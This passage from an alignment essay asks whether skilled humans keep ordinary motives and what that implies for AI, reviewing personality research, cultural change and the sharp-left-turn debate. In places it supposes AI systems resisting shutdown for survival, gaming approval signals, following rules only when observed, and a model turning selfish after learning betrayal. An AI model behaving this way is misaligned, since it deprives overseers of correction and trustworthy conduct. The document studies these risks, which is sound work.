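The survey asked people to say in their own words what made their lives worth living. Researchers had already asked the same question of two older and somewhat less exceptional groups. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) describes these groups as 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13 and who, by middle age, had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents.

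| What makes life worth living? | Mentioned family (men / women) | Mentioned work (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in childhood | 60% / 69% | 12% / 14% |
| Top 0.5% in childhood | 60% / 66% | 20% / 18% |
| Top 0.01% in childhood | 68% / 75% | 18% / 25% |
| Elite doctoral students | 65% / 74% | 21% / 23% |

These are ordinary answers. Even people with outstanding careers mentioned their families about three times as often as their work. They also mentioned family at least twice as often as work when asked what they needed for a fulfilled life. About four in five of those who reported an income were married, and nearly three-quarters of the former doctoral students had children.

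The survey has no general-population comparison for these questions, so we can't tell whether 68% is high or low. The nearest substitute is to compare the able groups with each other. People in the top 0.01% mentioned family slightly more than people in the top 1%, whereas we would expect them to mention it less if extreme ability made people care less about family. They also mentioned work more, so perhaps both matter a little more to them, or perhaps they just wrote longer answers. The groups also grew up at slightly different times, so we can't conclude much from small differences between them.

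On several standard questionnaires about life satisfaction and other aspects of well-being, all four groups scored on average in the top quarter of the general population. This is some evidence against the idea that brilliant people are miserable because they can't have what other people enjoy, although the groups were also much richer than average.

What people say they value on a survey, such as family, may differ from what they do. Looking back over the previous 15 years, the men in the top 0.01% estimated that they had spent 48 hours a week on their careers and 34 on family, relatives and running the home. The women among the former doctoral students estimated 44 hours on their careers and 52 on family and home. But hours are a poor measure of devotion too, since someone may work long hours mainly to support a family, or because their job demands it, even if they care more about their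 children.

Survey participants could either keep a $20 gift card for taking part or donate the money to a scholarship fund for talented teenagers from poor households. About 70% of each group donated it. This is weak evidence of generosity, because $20 means little to people with a median income above $100,000, and nobody offered a comparison group the same choice.

The participants also differed a lot from one another. About a quarter of the women in both groups would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men. On average, the men cared more about a high income, taking risks and being the best in their field, while the women cared more about close relationships, part-time work and making sure that nobody goes without. Men and women barely differed in how much they wanted to improve the human condition or develop their intellectual interests.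 Among those in the top 0.01%, 67% of the men were proudest of something to do with family and 22% of something to do with work, compared with 49% and 37% of the women.

The researchers note that these average differences between men and women resemble those in the general population. This suggests that people with extreme ability still have the usual variety of priorities, and can differ over them for much the same reasons as anyone else.

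Gifted teenagers' goals vary similarly. In *Doing Well and Doing Good*, Yang and Cho (2026) asked 83 gifted high-school students in South Korea to rate the importance of various life goals. Some gave high ratings to both achievement goals and social goals, such as helping others or staying close to friends and family, while others rated both relatively low. The students who rated both highly reported more supportive families but no more stress from studying. Like the American survey, the study had no comparison group of ordinary students, and its measures of goals were fairly unreliable. But Yang and Cho cite earlier research in which gifted teenagers reported stronger prosocial goals than their peers.

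### Intelligence and personality

Far more people have taken tests of intelligence and personality than have answered surveys about what makes life worth living. Many personality traits describe what a person tends to enjoy, fear or care about, though they are not quite motives. If great intelligence came with strange motives, we might expect some sign of this in the correlations between intelligence and personality.

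These correlations are easy to overestimate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance.

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 272 samples containing 162,636 people. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combined a larger and older collection of research, dating from between 1925 and 2013 according to *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*. Both used the Big Five, the most common way of dividing personality into broad traits.

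| Trait | People who score high tend to | Correlation with intelligence (Anglim and colleagues) | Correlation with intelligence (Stanek and Ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | enjoy ideas, art and novelty | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism | worry and feel low | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Extraversion | seek company and excitement | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | care about others and get on with them | 0.00 | −0.01 |
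| Conscientiousness | work hard and keep things in order | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The table suggests that intelligent people are a little more curious and calmer than average, but otherwise much like everyone else. Even openness shares only about 3% or 4% of its variance with intelligence.

Some parts of the broad traits correlate more strongly with intelligence, however. In Stanek and Ones's figures, the enjoyment of ideas, one part of openness, correlates 0.31 with intelligence, and industriousness, one part of conscientiousness, correlates 0.27. The link with industriousness disappears when conscientiousness is measured as a whole, partly because caution and a liking for order do not follow the same pattern. *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), the journal article on the same project, emphasises that the links go well beyond openness.

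Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2018), in *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, tested 365 German adults and found that the Big Five together accounted for 4% of the variation in fluid reasoning and 14% of the variation in crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. When the researchers divided each broad trait into three narrower ones, the figures rose to 8% and 23%. The link with knowledge may be stronger because people who like ideas read more and so learn more. If so, part of the correlation comes from motives shaping ability and not the other way round.

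A correlation from a sample of mostly ordinary people could miss a sharp change among the most intelligent one in 10,000. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relations between personality and intelligence and found very little sign of them, and Rammstedt and colleagues found none. If the relation is linear, someone in the top 0.01% of intelligence, about 3.7 standard deviations above average, should on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in openness (3.7 × 0.17). That would make them more open than roughly three-quarters of the population and average in agreeableness.

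This is an extrapolation, since very few people in these samples were near that extreme. The same calculation does reasonably well at a less extreme level. For the top 2%, it predicts a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in openness, and Fries, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, cite a meta-analysis that found a difference of 0.47 for gifted people.

Fries and colleagues also surveyed 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test, and compared them with three large groups. The clearest difference was in sociability, where Mensa members scored between 0.5 and 1.1 standard deviations lower, depending on the group. In the group with the widest gap, about 86% of people were more sociable than the average Mensa member. Mensa members were also less anxious, less sentimental and less dependent on other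 people.

These gaps are much bigger than the broad correlations would predict, and I.Q. may not be the main reason. Most people who could join Mensa never do, and those who join may be looking for company they have trouble finding elsewhere. The comparison groups weren't random samples either. The largest was about 100,000 people who chose to take a personality test online.

The bigger problem for the argument from human experts is that intelligence is not the same as skill. The two are only weakly related in chess, so studies of intelligent people are at best indirect evidence about grandmasters. The personality research is useful mainly because it rules out the worry that whatever makes people good at thinking also makes them stop caring about others.

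### Altruism, cooperation and dark traits

Concern for other people is the human motive that matters most for AI safety. In their book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones conclude that agreeableness has fewer and weaker links to ability than any other Big Five trait. Its narrower parts are mostly unrelated to ability too. Cooperation and politeness both correlate 0.00 with intelligence, and nurturance (a tendency to look after others) correlates 0.02. The correlation for trust in other people is slightly higher, at 0.07.

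Compassion looks like an exception, with a correlation of 0.21 with intelligence. This figure needs caution because it covers 357,568 people in only 17 samples, and one survey, Project Talent, probably supplied most of the people. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, note that when leaving out this survey changed a result, it usually made the result weaker. For fluid ability, where they had 42 samples, the correlation with compassion was slightly negative (−0.05). The safest reading is that compassion has no strong and consistent relation to intelligence.

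Intelligence also seems to have little to do with nastiness. Psychologists call Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy the "dark triad". *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reviewed 143 studies and found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three traits. There was one small exception within psychopathy: people who scored higher on Factor 2, the component covering impulsive and antisocial behaviour, tended to be slightly less intelligent. Stanek and Ones similarly report correlations with intelligence of 0.01 for Machiavellianism and 0.03 for narcissism.

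Yann LeCun's claim that intelligence is unrelated to the desire to dominate is nearly right. In Stanek and Ones's data, the personality trait of dominance correlates 0.09 with intelligence across 159 samples, which means the two share less than 1% of their variance. The trait probably also includes a good deal of harmless behavior, such as being willing to take charge of meetings.

The Mensa members scored higher than the comparison groups on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. The gap ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, so the average member outscored about 61% to 77% of people, depending on the comparison group. Fries and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to behave fairly and prosocially.

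That goes further than a questionnaire can support. Almost all the evidence here comes from people describing themselves, and a clever person who wanted to appear honest would know which answers to give, though most participants had nothing obvious to gain by it. A correlation of zero between intelligence and self-reported cooperation doesn't show how people of different abilities behave when they can cheat without being caught, or when being generous means giving something up, which would be better evidence.

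### The same kinds of motive with different weights

The claim that experts want what everyone else wants could mean that they have the same kinds of motive, or that they also give those motives the same weight. Two people share a kind of motive if the same thing matters to both of them at all, but they give it the same weight only if they would make the same trade-offs. Suppose two mathematicians both love their children and both want to prove a theorem, but one stops work at five every day and the other misses birthdays to keep working. They have the same kinds of motive, but the second gives the theorem more weight relative to family life.

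The choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month puts a limit on how much a person discounts the future. If impatience is the only consideration, a person who takes the money now values a dollar next month at less than about 89 cents today (3,400 divided by 3,800), while a person who waits values it at about 89 cents or more. Both want money, so the chess players and the students differed, at most, in how much weight they gave the future.

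Most of the other differences in this evidence are also in how much people care about the same things. Intelligent people tend to enjoy ideas more, but nearly everyone is curious about something. Mensa members report less interest in socialising, but the average member is still well within the normal human range. The men and women in the American survey disagreed about how important income and community are, but their neighbours would understand nearly all of these concerns.

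The evidence that experts share the same *kinds* of motive is a little weaker than it looks, because a questionnaire can only detect concerns its designers thought of. If a grandmaster had a wish that no ordinary person has, an agreeableness scale would not reveal it. Open-ended questions are less limited. When people in the American survey were asked what they needed for a fulfilled life, at least 30% of each group mentioned neither family nor work. Those answers could have been about friendship, health, faith or many other things, and it would be surprising if any were truly alien. Marriages, children and complaints about working hours are also evidence of familiar motives, and they don't depend on a questionnaire's design.

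The second step of the argument, that motives vary much less than skill, can't be literally a claim about numbers, because there is no common scale for comparing variation in chess ratings with variation in love of family. It is more plausible as a claim about the kinds of motives people have. Hardly anyone could match Najdorf's blindfold exhibition, but most people have felt the motives he had for giving it. The step is much more doubtful as a claim about how much weight people give each motive. Among equally talented people, some would give up almost anything for a theorem and others would rather be at home.

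How much weight someone gives each motive can matter as much as which motives they have. A person who would ruin a colleague for a promotion may want status, money and affection, as everyone else does, but give the colleague's interests very little weight. Less weight on the other player's share would also be enough to explain why the language model became more selfish after learning to betray its partner, without any inhuman motive. A chess master's extra patience about money is harmless, but an equally large drop in how much someone cares about other people would not be.

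## Did reading, number and science change what people want?

Reading, number and science have probably left people's drives much as they were, but many learned values have changed in the societies that developed them. People still get hungry, fall in love and worry about what their neighbours think. But they have far fewer children than their great-grandparents did, and people who live by buying and selling tend to treat strangers more fairly than other people do.

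This history is relevant to the argument from human experts because it includes the largest gain in ability that human minds have ever made. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations, which left little time for genetic change. Some changes did occur, such as many adults gaining the ability to digest milk, but none explains why people can now build aeroplanes.

### How culture accumulates

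In cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, adds to it, and passes on the result. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this explains human success better than individual cleverness does. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can destroy vitamin B1 in the body unless prepared properly. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the full preparation. They skipped part of it, grew weaker on full stomachs, and died.

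Writing built up in the same way. Boyd (2010), in *Primed for Reading*, credits it to scribes, priests and printers who devised writing systems over a few thousand years. None of them could have invented these systems alone, but a child can now learn one in a few years.

Culture shapes people's motives as well as their skills. Children learn what is worth wanting and who deserves fair treatment from other people, often the same adults who teach them to count.

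The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture also supplies some of the mechanisms people think with. Reading is the clearest case, since nobody is born with a mechanism for it. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes makes the same claim about imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people believe and want). She thinks babies learn to imitate partly because adults copy their expressions, which lets the babies connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one. She also cites deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up using an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for mental states. They often failed to predict what a mistaken person would do, and they improved after learning more of those signs.

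Critics object that children master grammar on less evidence than learning alone seems to require. They also point to experiments in which infants seem to notice other people's false beliefs before anyone could have taught them much, although some of those results have been hard to repeat. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't pick up language or learn to understand other minds as well as humans do, so genes must explain part of the difference.

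Heyes accepts that last point. She thinks genetic evolution gave humans a more sociable temperament, a bias towards attending to faces and voices, and a greater capacity to learn, and that the rest came from culture. So even Heyes, who gives culture an unusually large role, attributes the wish for company to genes. If her critics are right, culture changed less of the mind than she thinks, and neither side claims that it removed a drive.

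### What learning to read does to a brain

Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn recent inventions such as reading by reusing older brain circuits, an idea they call neuronal recycling. The new skill needs what they call a neuronal niche, which *A cultural side effect* explains as an existing system that already does something similar and is flexible enough to take on the new use. For reading, the niche is a patch of visual cortex on the left side of the brain that helps to recognise shapes. In readers it responds strongly to writing, and researchers call it the visual word form area.

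Number seems to work similarly, as the scans of professional mathematicians suggested. According to *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions*, people in all cultures have an old brain system for judging quantities, and educated adults also use it to connect number symbols with quantities. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* explains that recycling, in the strict sense, means the older function partly survives and limits what the brain can easily learn.

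In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. Eleven of the schooled group had similar social and economic backgrounds to the illiterate participants, so the researchers could check that they weren't just measuring the effects of poverty. They also compared the adult learners with the schooled group to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

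People in the scanner looked at sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The better someone could read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to letters. In readers, written sentences activated nearly the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language, and one area that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to speech as it did in non-readers.

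Nearly all of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. The response to letters rose sharply between the illiterate group and the late learners, then levelled off. The Brazilian late learners, however, used a wider network on both sides of the brain, probably because reading still took them more effort.

Learning to read may also have had a drawback. In the visual word form area, readers responded modestly less to faces than non-readers did. Each person's strongest response to faces didn't change, but the response in the surrounding tissue was weaker. This reduction was clearest in people who had gone to school as children, so the late learners seem to have gained most of the benefits with less of the drawback.

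In a larger study, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019), Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues found no reduction in readers' responses to faces or other objects. They scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019). *The emergence of the visual word form*, a study of children learning to read, offers a model that could reconcile the two results. In its model, many patches of a young child's visual cortex have no fixed function yet, and reading takes over some that would otherwise have come to respond to faces or tools. Learning to read would then limit how far responses to faces and tools develop, without reducing those already there.

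These studies are useful for thinking about whether motives are preserved when someone learns a new skill, because a person who learns to read at forty already has a full set of motives. But the researchers measured vision and language, not what anyone wanted. The weaker response to faces is not evidence of coldness in readers, just as it wasn't in mathematicians. It does show that even a benign skill can have side effects on a neighbouring ability, though researchers disagree about these effects even after scanning more than 150 people.

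### What people want across cultures

Surveys suggest that people in very different countries have broadly similar concerns. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in dozens of countries how much they cared about values such as security, achievement, tradition and the welfare of others. The answers tend to form a similar pattern across countries. For example, people who care a lot about power usually care less about equality, and people who love novelty usually care less about tradition. In most countries, people rank kindness to those close to them near the top and power near the bottom. In a later survey of 27 societies, a team that included the psychologist Douglas Kenrick found that people gave higher priority to looking after family and keeping a partner than to finding new partners.

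However, many of the people in this research were students or teachers, and nearly all could read. Their answers show that values don't differ greatly between literate people in Brazil and Japan, but we can't tell from them how literacy affected values.

Societies with little or no writing are better evidence. Anthropologists find marriage, gossip, grief and competition for status in them too. Henrich and his colleagues worked in 15 societies, including foragers, herders and city workers, and needed a reward that everyone would value. They used cash, which they say had value everywhere because everyone wants steel, salt and sugar, if nothing else. That is weak evidence about love or ambition, but it shows that people with very different ways of life share some wants.

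### Fairness to strangers

The cash was for experiments on fairness, which give much better evidence that values can change. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) had 2,148 people play games for about a day's local wage. The players were anonymous to each other and played each game once.

The simplest game was the Dictator Game, which Jiao and colleagues also used to test their language model. One player decides how to divide a sum of money, and the other has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. In the Third-Party Punishment Game, an onlooker can give up some of their own money to fine a player who made a stingy offer.

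The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that came from shops and markets, averaged over each community. It ranged from 0% among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to 100% in Accra and in a community in Missouri. They also recorded whether each person was Christian or Muslim, rather than a follower of a local religion or none.

Average offers in the Dictator Game ranged from 26% of the money in one society to 47% in another, and people in communities with more market trade offered more. An extra 20 percentage points of market integration went with offers roughly 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Differences in market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in average Dictator Game offers across societies.

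Christians and Muslims also offered more, by 6 to 10 points in some comparisons. Unlike the effect of markets, this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for which continent people lived on, because the few followers of local religions were concentrated in particular places.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. With other factors held constant, the statistical model predicted that the most common choice would be to accept any offer, even nothing, in a community of 50, and to punish any offer below an equal split in a community of 5,000.

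The result that bears most directly on reading and number is easy to overlook. The researchers also measured people's education, and it did not significantly predict offers in any of the three games. So there is no sign here that schooling by itself makes people fairer or meaner to strangers, whereas living among people who trade seems to matter quite a lot. This fits preservation fairly well, because the values went with a way of life more than with a skill. (It isn't conclusive, since a small effect of education could have escaped notice.)

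The study has other limits. The researchers observed each society at only one time, so they can't rule out that fair-minded people found it easier to develop markets. People in two New Guinea societies made fairly high offers even though they had hardly any market trade. The model for the Dictator Game explained only about 10% of the variation between individual offers.

Generous players may have valued fairness or just feared punishment. Nobody could punish anyone in the Dictator Game, so their generosity there suggests that they valued fairness. Strangely, adding an onlooker who could punish usually lowered offers, and the researchers had no explanation.

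Foragers who make low offers may still care about fairness. The Hadza, for example, share meat widely within their camps. Players in the games had no information about friendship, kinship or status, so they had to fall back on local norms for dealing with outsiders. The societies differ mainly in whom people think they should treat fairly, and many foragers have had little need for a norm about anonymous strangers.

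Henrich and colleagues think such norms extend an older social psychology that evolved for kin and long-term partners. That sounds like recycling, with old feelings applied to new people. But no one has traced fairness to a recycled brain area, as researchers have done for reading. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* defends the recycling hypothesis but says this is harder to do for many social inventions.

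Values can also change on a much larger scale. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the Christian belief in human equality before God helped to end slavery. It concludes that decent values depended on particular brains going through a particular history, so no one can just "raise the AI like a child" and expect the same result. Plenty of Christians defended slavery, so religion can't be the whole explanation. But values do seem to have depended on history, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that greater ability automatically brings better values.

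### Smaller families

Women around the world had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. In most rich countries the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without immigration. Parents who could easily feed eight children have one or two, the opposite of what we would expect if people were trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

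Some of this change came from circumstances rather than motives, and doesn't require parents to love children less. In many societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a couple with five births might raise only two or three. Children also became more expensive as schooling got longer, and women gained other ways to earn a living.

Wealth can't fully explain the fall in family size either. Births in France began to fall in the late 18th century, before the country industrialised, and elsewhere in Europe people who shared a language often began having smaller families at about the same time. This suggests that people also learned from each other how large a family should be.

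The drives behind reproduction seem to be intact. People still want sex, most still find babies appealing, and Europeans typically tell surveys that about two children would be ideal. Once contraception had separated sex from having children, people gave more weight to careers, comfort and each child's education. This is a familiar kind of trade-off to the people making it, although the outcome is drastically different for anyone who had counted on large families.

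### What human history predicts for AI

Contraception is also at the centre of a dispute about AI. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) compares AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on their genes, including through relatives). Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They had no concept of fitness, so they couldn't have done either for its sake. Their descendants understand the concept, but they have also invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

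Soares expects something similar in AI. He thinks a system can learn the same general lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so its ability will spread to tasks nobody trained it for, much as people reached the Moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineering. But he sees nothing comparable that pulls a system's aims towards what its developers want. He therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many new areas but its good behaviour does not carry over. For example, a system that learned in training to let operators shut it down might start to resist, because survival is useful for almost any goal.

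Part of this example supports preservation, although it is usually used to argue for pessimism. Soares himself points out that people don't long to rewire their brains so that they enjoy food only when it helps them reproduce. Humans gained enormous abilities and kept their drives. They never had the aim that evolution selected for, and new technology made this obvious.

If the analogy holds, the values a model learns before its abilities grow rapidly matter a lot. A model that cared about people might go on caring, as people go on enjoying dinner. But a model that had learned only to like signs of approval could find a new way to get them without helping anyone, much as people use condoms to have sex without conceiving. Developers might not be able to tell the two models apart beforehand, because both would behave well until the new option appeared.

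Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the analogy is a mistake. Evolution changes genes slowly over generations, while a brain learns constantly within one lifetime. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, cultural change is about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

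Pope argues that this is why human abilities shot up, and that AI developers have no similar reserve to release. They put most of their effort into training a single large model directly, rather than training billions of learners from scratch, deleting them and then making one small change to the design. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but he thinks we can learn nothing from human evolution about how that would go.

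He also rejects the moral of the condom story. A forager and a modern office worker have similar genes but grew up with different experiences, so he regards them as two separate "training runs" rather than one mind that was trained to want children and changed its aim when contraception arrived. Like Turner, he prefers to compare AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime. He expects methods for making AI systems behave well to keep working through most advances in ability, though he urges researchers to measure this. He worries more about systems that repeatedly choose their own training data.

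Another difference is that natural selection couldn't have aimed people's motives at genetic fitness, because no ancestor had that concept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a language model learns early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so training has a chance to attach motives to those concepts. The essay also concedes that a system can understand a concept well without caring about it.

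The dispute is still open. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of it, reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. One reader commented that abilities will probably keep growing smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what is missing. The reviewer replied that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet, though he admitted that his paraphrase was uncharitable.

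Pope is right that evolution and AI training are very different processes, but his objection also weakens the hopeful reading of human history. If every generation is a new training run, no single mind went from foraging to particle physics with its motives intact. Each baby started with much the same inherited drives and then learned what its society taught. The survival of hunger and affection over 5,000 years is therefore much better evidence about genes than about whether motives survive training.

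Learned values had no such reset, and they were the motives that changed. A language model's honesty or kindness is closer to a learned value than to a drive, because the model acquired it from text and later training. Further reinforcement learning usually adjusts the same model that holds those values, and the model has no genome to restore them if they fade.

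## Why do highly skilled people keep human drives?

Highly skilled people probably keep human drives because learning a skill doesn't change what produces those drives. A grandmaster has the same inherited systems for hunger, affection and shame as everyone else, and these keep working despite thousands of hours of chess. The people around the grandmaster also keep reacting to much more than how well the grandmaster plays.

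The analogy with AI depends on whether these causes also apply to AI. If grandmasters keep ordinary human motives because of circuits in the brainstem, and a language model has nothing like those circuits, then even a large number of such grandmasters would be little evidence about the model's motives.

### Shared genes

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how human nature can be universal when each person has a unique combination of genes. Their answer concerns complex adaptations. These are traits that need many genes working together and that evolved because they helped our ancestors or their relatives reproduce. Lungs are an example, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that much of the mind also consists of complex adaptations.

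The parts of a complex adaptation have to fit each other, which limits how much they can vary. A car runs just as well with a radiator hose of another colour and a bit worse with a worn part, but it won't run if someone completely redesigns one part and leaves the rest alone. People's stomachs vary in size and shape, but they all have the same basic design.

Sexual reproduction strengthens the argument, because it shuffles the parents' genes in every child. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each found in only 10% of people. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and that person's children would probably not inherit all six. Natural selection could hardly favour any of the genes, since they would almost never do anything useful. If 99% of people carried each gene, about 94% would have all six.

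Complex adaptations have to evolve step by step. One gene becomes nearly universal, then a second gene that depends on it becomes useful, and so on. By the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, almost everyone has it. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. Einstein may have had a lucky combination of fairly common gene variants, but he didn't have a new kind of brain, and there is no reason to think he had a new set of drives.

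Tooby and Cosmides accept that people differ genetically. They think much of the variation evolved as a defence against parasites, which adapt to one host's proteins and then have to adapt again to the next host's. They compare people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the others, but all three have the same rooms. On this view, inherited differences in personality are mostly side effects or genetic noise, and are more likely to make a drive stronger or weaker than to add or remove one. That fits the survey evidence, in which exceptionally able people had familiar kinds of motive but weighted them differently.

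Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay found exceptions. A gene that is useful only while it is rare, like some genes for disease resistance, can stay at a middling frequency for a very long time. A gene can also spread when only 20% of people carry another gene it depends on, although selection for it is then only a fifth as strong. One commenter suggested that several personality types might persist because each does well while it is uncommon. A readiness to exploit people could be one of these, since it works best when most other people are trusting. These objections seem right, so kindness is less certain than hunger to be part of everyone's inheritance.

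The best explanation of why grandmasters have ordinary drives is that they inherited them, as other humans do. A language model has no genes or human ancestors, so the same explanation is a reason not to assume that it has these drives. Yudkowsky drew a similar warning from the argument. Every intelligent mind we have met shares our basic design, so we don't think to ask whether a new mind can feel joy, just as we don't check a room for oxygen.

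A language model's closest equivalent to this inheritance is pretraining on text by people, nearly all of whom have these drives. The model can learn from millions of examples what jealous people say and do, but it doesn't inherit whatever produces jealousy in a brain. We don't know how much that difference matters.

Genes also have a kind of lock that a model may lack. Once many other genes depend on a gene, a mutation in it tends to break something important, so the gene rarely changes. A model's good values would be similarly safe if its skills depended on them, since training could not weaken the values without making the model worse at its work. It is hard to see why skill at proving theorems would depend on kindness. (Honesty about whether a proof really works might be a partial exception.)

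### Rewards that learning does not rewrite

Shared genes explain where drives come from, but not why the drives persist through twenty years of practice. Byrnes offers an explanation based on his theory that the brain is divided into a learning system and a steering system.

According to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay about the theory, the learning system consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth but gradually builds a model of the world and learns to make plans. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. It is mostly hardwired and produces the rewards that the learning system learns from. Squirrels and humans have fairly similar learning systems, but only squirrels find burying nuts inherently rewarding.

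On this theory, a chess master's 50,000 patterns are stored in the learning system, and acquiring them doesn't change the circuits that make food pleasant and loneliness painful. The steering system can rewire a little, but much less than the cortex can. It also keeps producing rewards throughout life, so if ten years of study dulled someone's interest in company, the next enjoyable dinner with friends would start to bring it back.

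In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that even lofty motives, such as the desires for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards, just as basic ones do.

One difficulty is that the brainstem has no concept of justice. In an example from Asterisk, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of another scientist he admires. Nothing in the steering system represents scientists or admiration, and where those concepts would end up in the cortex was unpredictable when that system evolved.

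Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits in the learning system that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict something the steering system is about to do, such as trigger laughter or tears. A baby laughs when tickled because it detects a hint of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought tend to come before laughter. Years later it might respond to a joke about the boss, which has a similar mixture of threat and safety. In this way the brain connects new knowledge to old drives. Someone who learns chess still wants admiration and now also feels proud of a clever sacrifice.

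Some evidence supports the theory. Asterisk cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We might expect this if most of the specific instructions that evolved were there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards.

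Songbirds show that an innate reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then signal how closely each note it sings matches that memory. These error signals weaken when the bird performs for a mate. None of this proves that Thought Assessors exist, and according to Asterisk, Byrnes's account of particular social instincts is still incomplete. Testing it properly may require very large brain-mapping projects.

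Approval Reward, as Byrnes calls it, is the part of the theory that matters most for AI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) describes a person and an acquaintance, Zoe, who are paying attention to each other. The person feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. The reward then spreads to times when Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects that most people get such rewards thousands of times a day.

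Byrnes uses this to explain ordinary behaviour such as saving for a car. He thinks the saver, who seems to be suffering now for a benefit in three months, is mostly enjoying it already, because they feel proud of the plan and tell their friends about it, or at least imagine telling them. If he is right, the same is probably true of a young chess player who spends Saturday studying endgames. Much of what keeps experts practising would then be a very common social motive.

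Approval Reward differs from the rewards that AI developers usually give. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want the programmer to notice it following the rules, so it could still break them when nobody is looking. In humans, the brain's reward system responds to the person's own thoughts and plans, so a plan to cheat can feel shameful before the person acts on it.

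Byrnes thinks that whether AI systems will have Approval Reward depends on how people build them. In his view, today's language models show some of the behaviour that goes with it because they learned to imitate people who have it. Optimists take this as a good sign, while pessimists say the behaviour is fake or fragile. Byrnes doesn't take a side, since he doesn't expect language models to become general AI. He thinks it's clear that systems that learn mainly from reinforcement won't have Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

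A more hopeful commenter on the same essay thought it quite feasible to build sophisticated AI systems that don't behave like frightening maximizers, since developers already seem to be doing so. This is a fair point about current systems, but it leaves open what keeps them that way.

Byrnes also points out that some people are highly capable without the usual social drives. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, make elaborate plans and accurately describe what is honourable, but being honourable doesn't motivate them. So general intelligence doesn't require ordinary social drives, and we can't count on a system acquiring them as it becomes cleverer.

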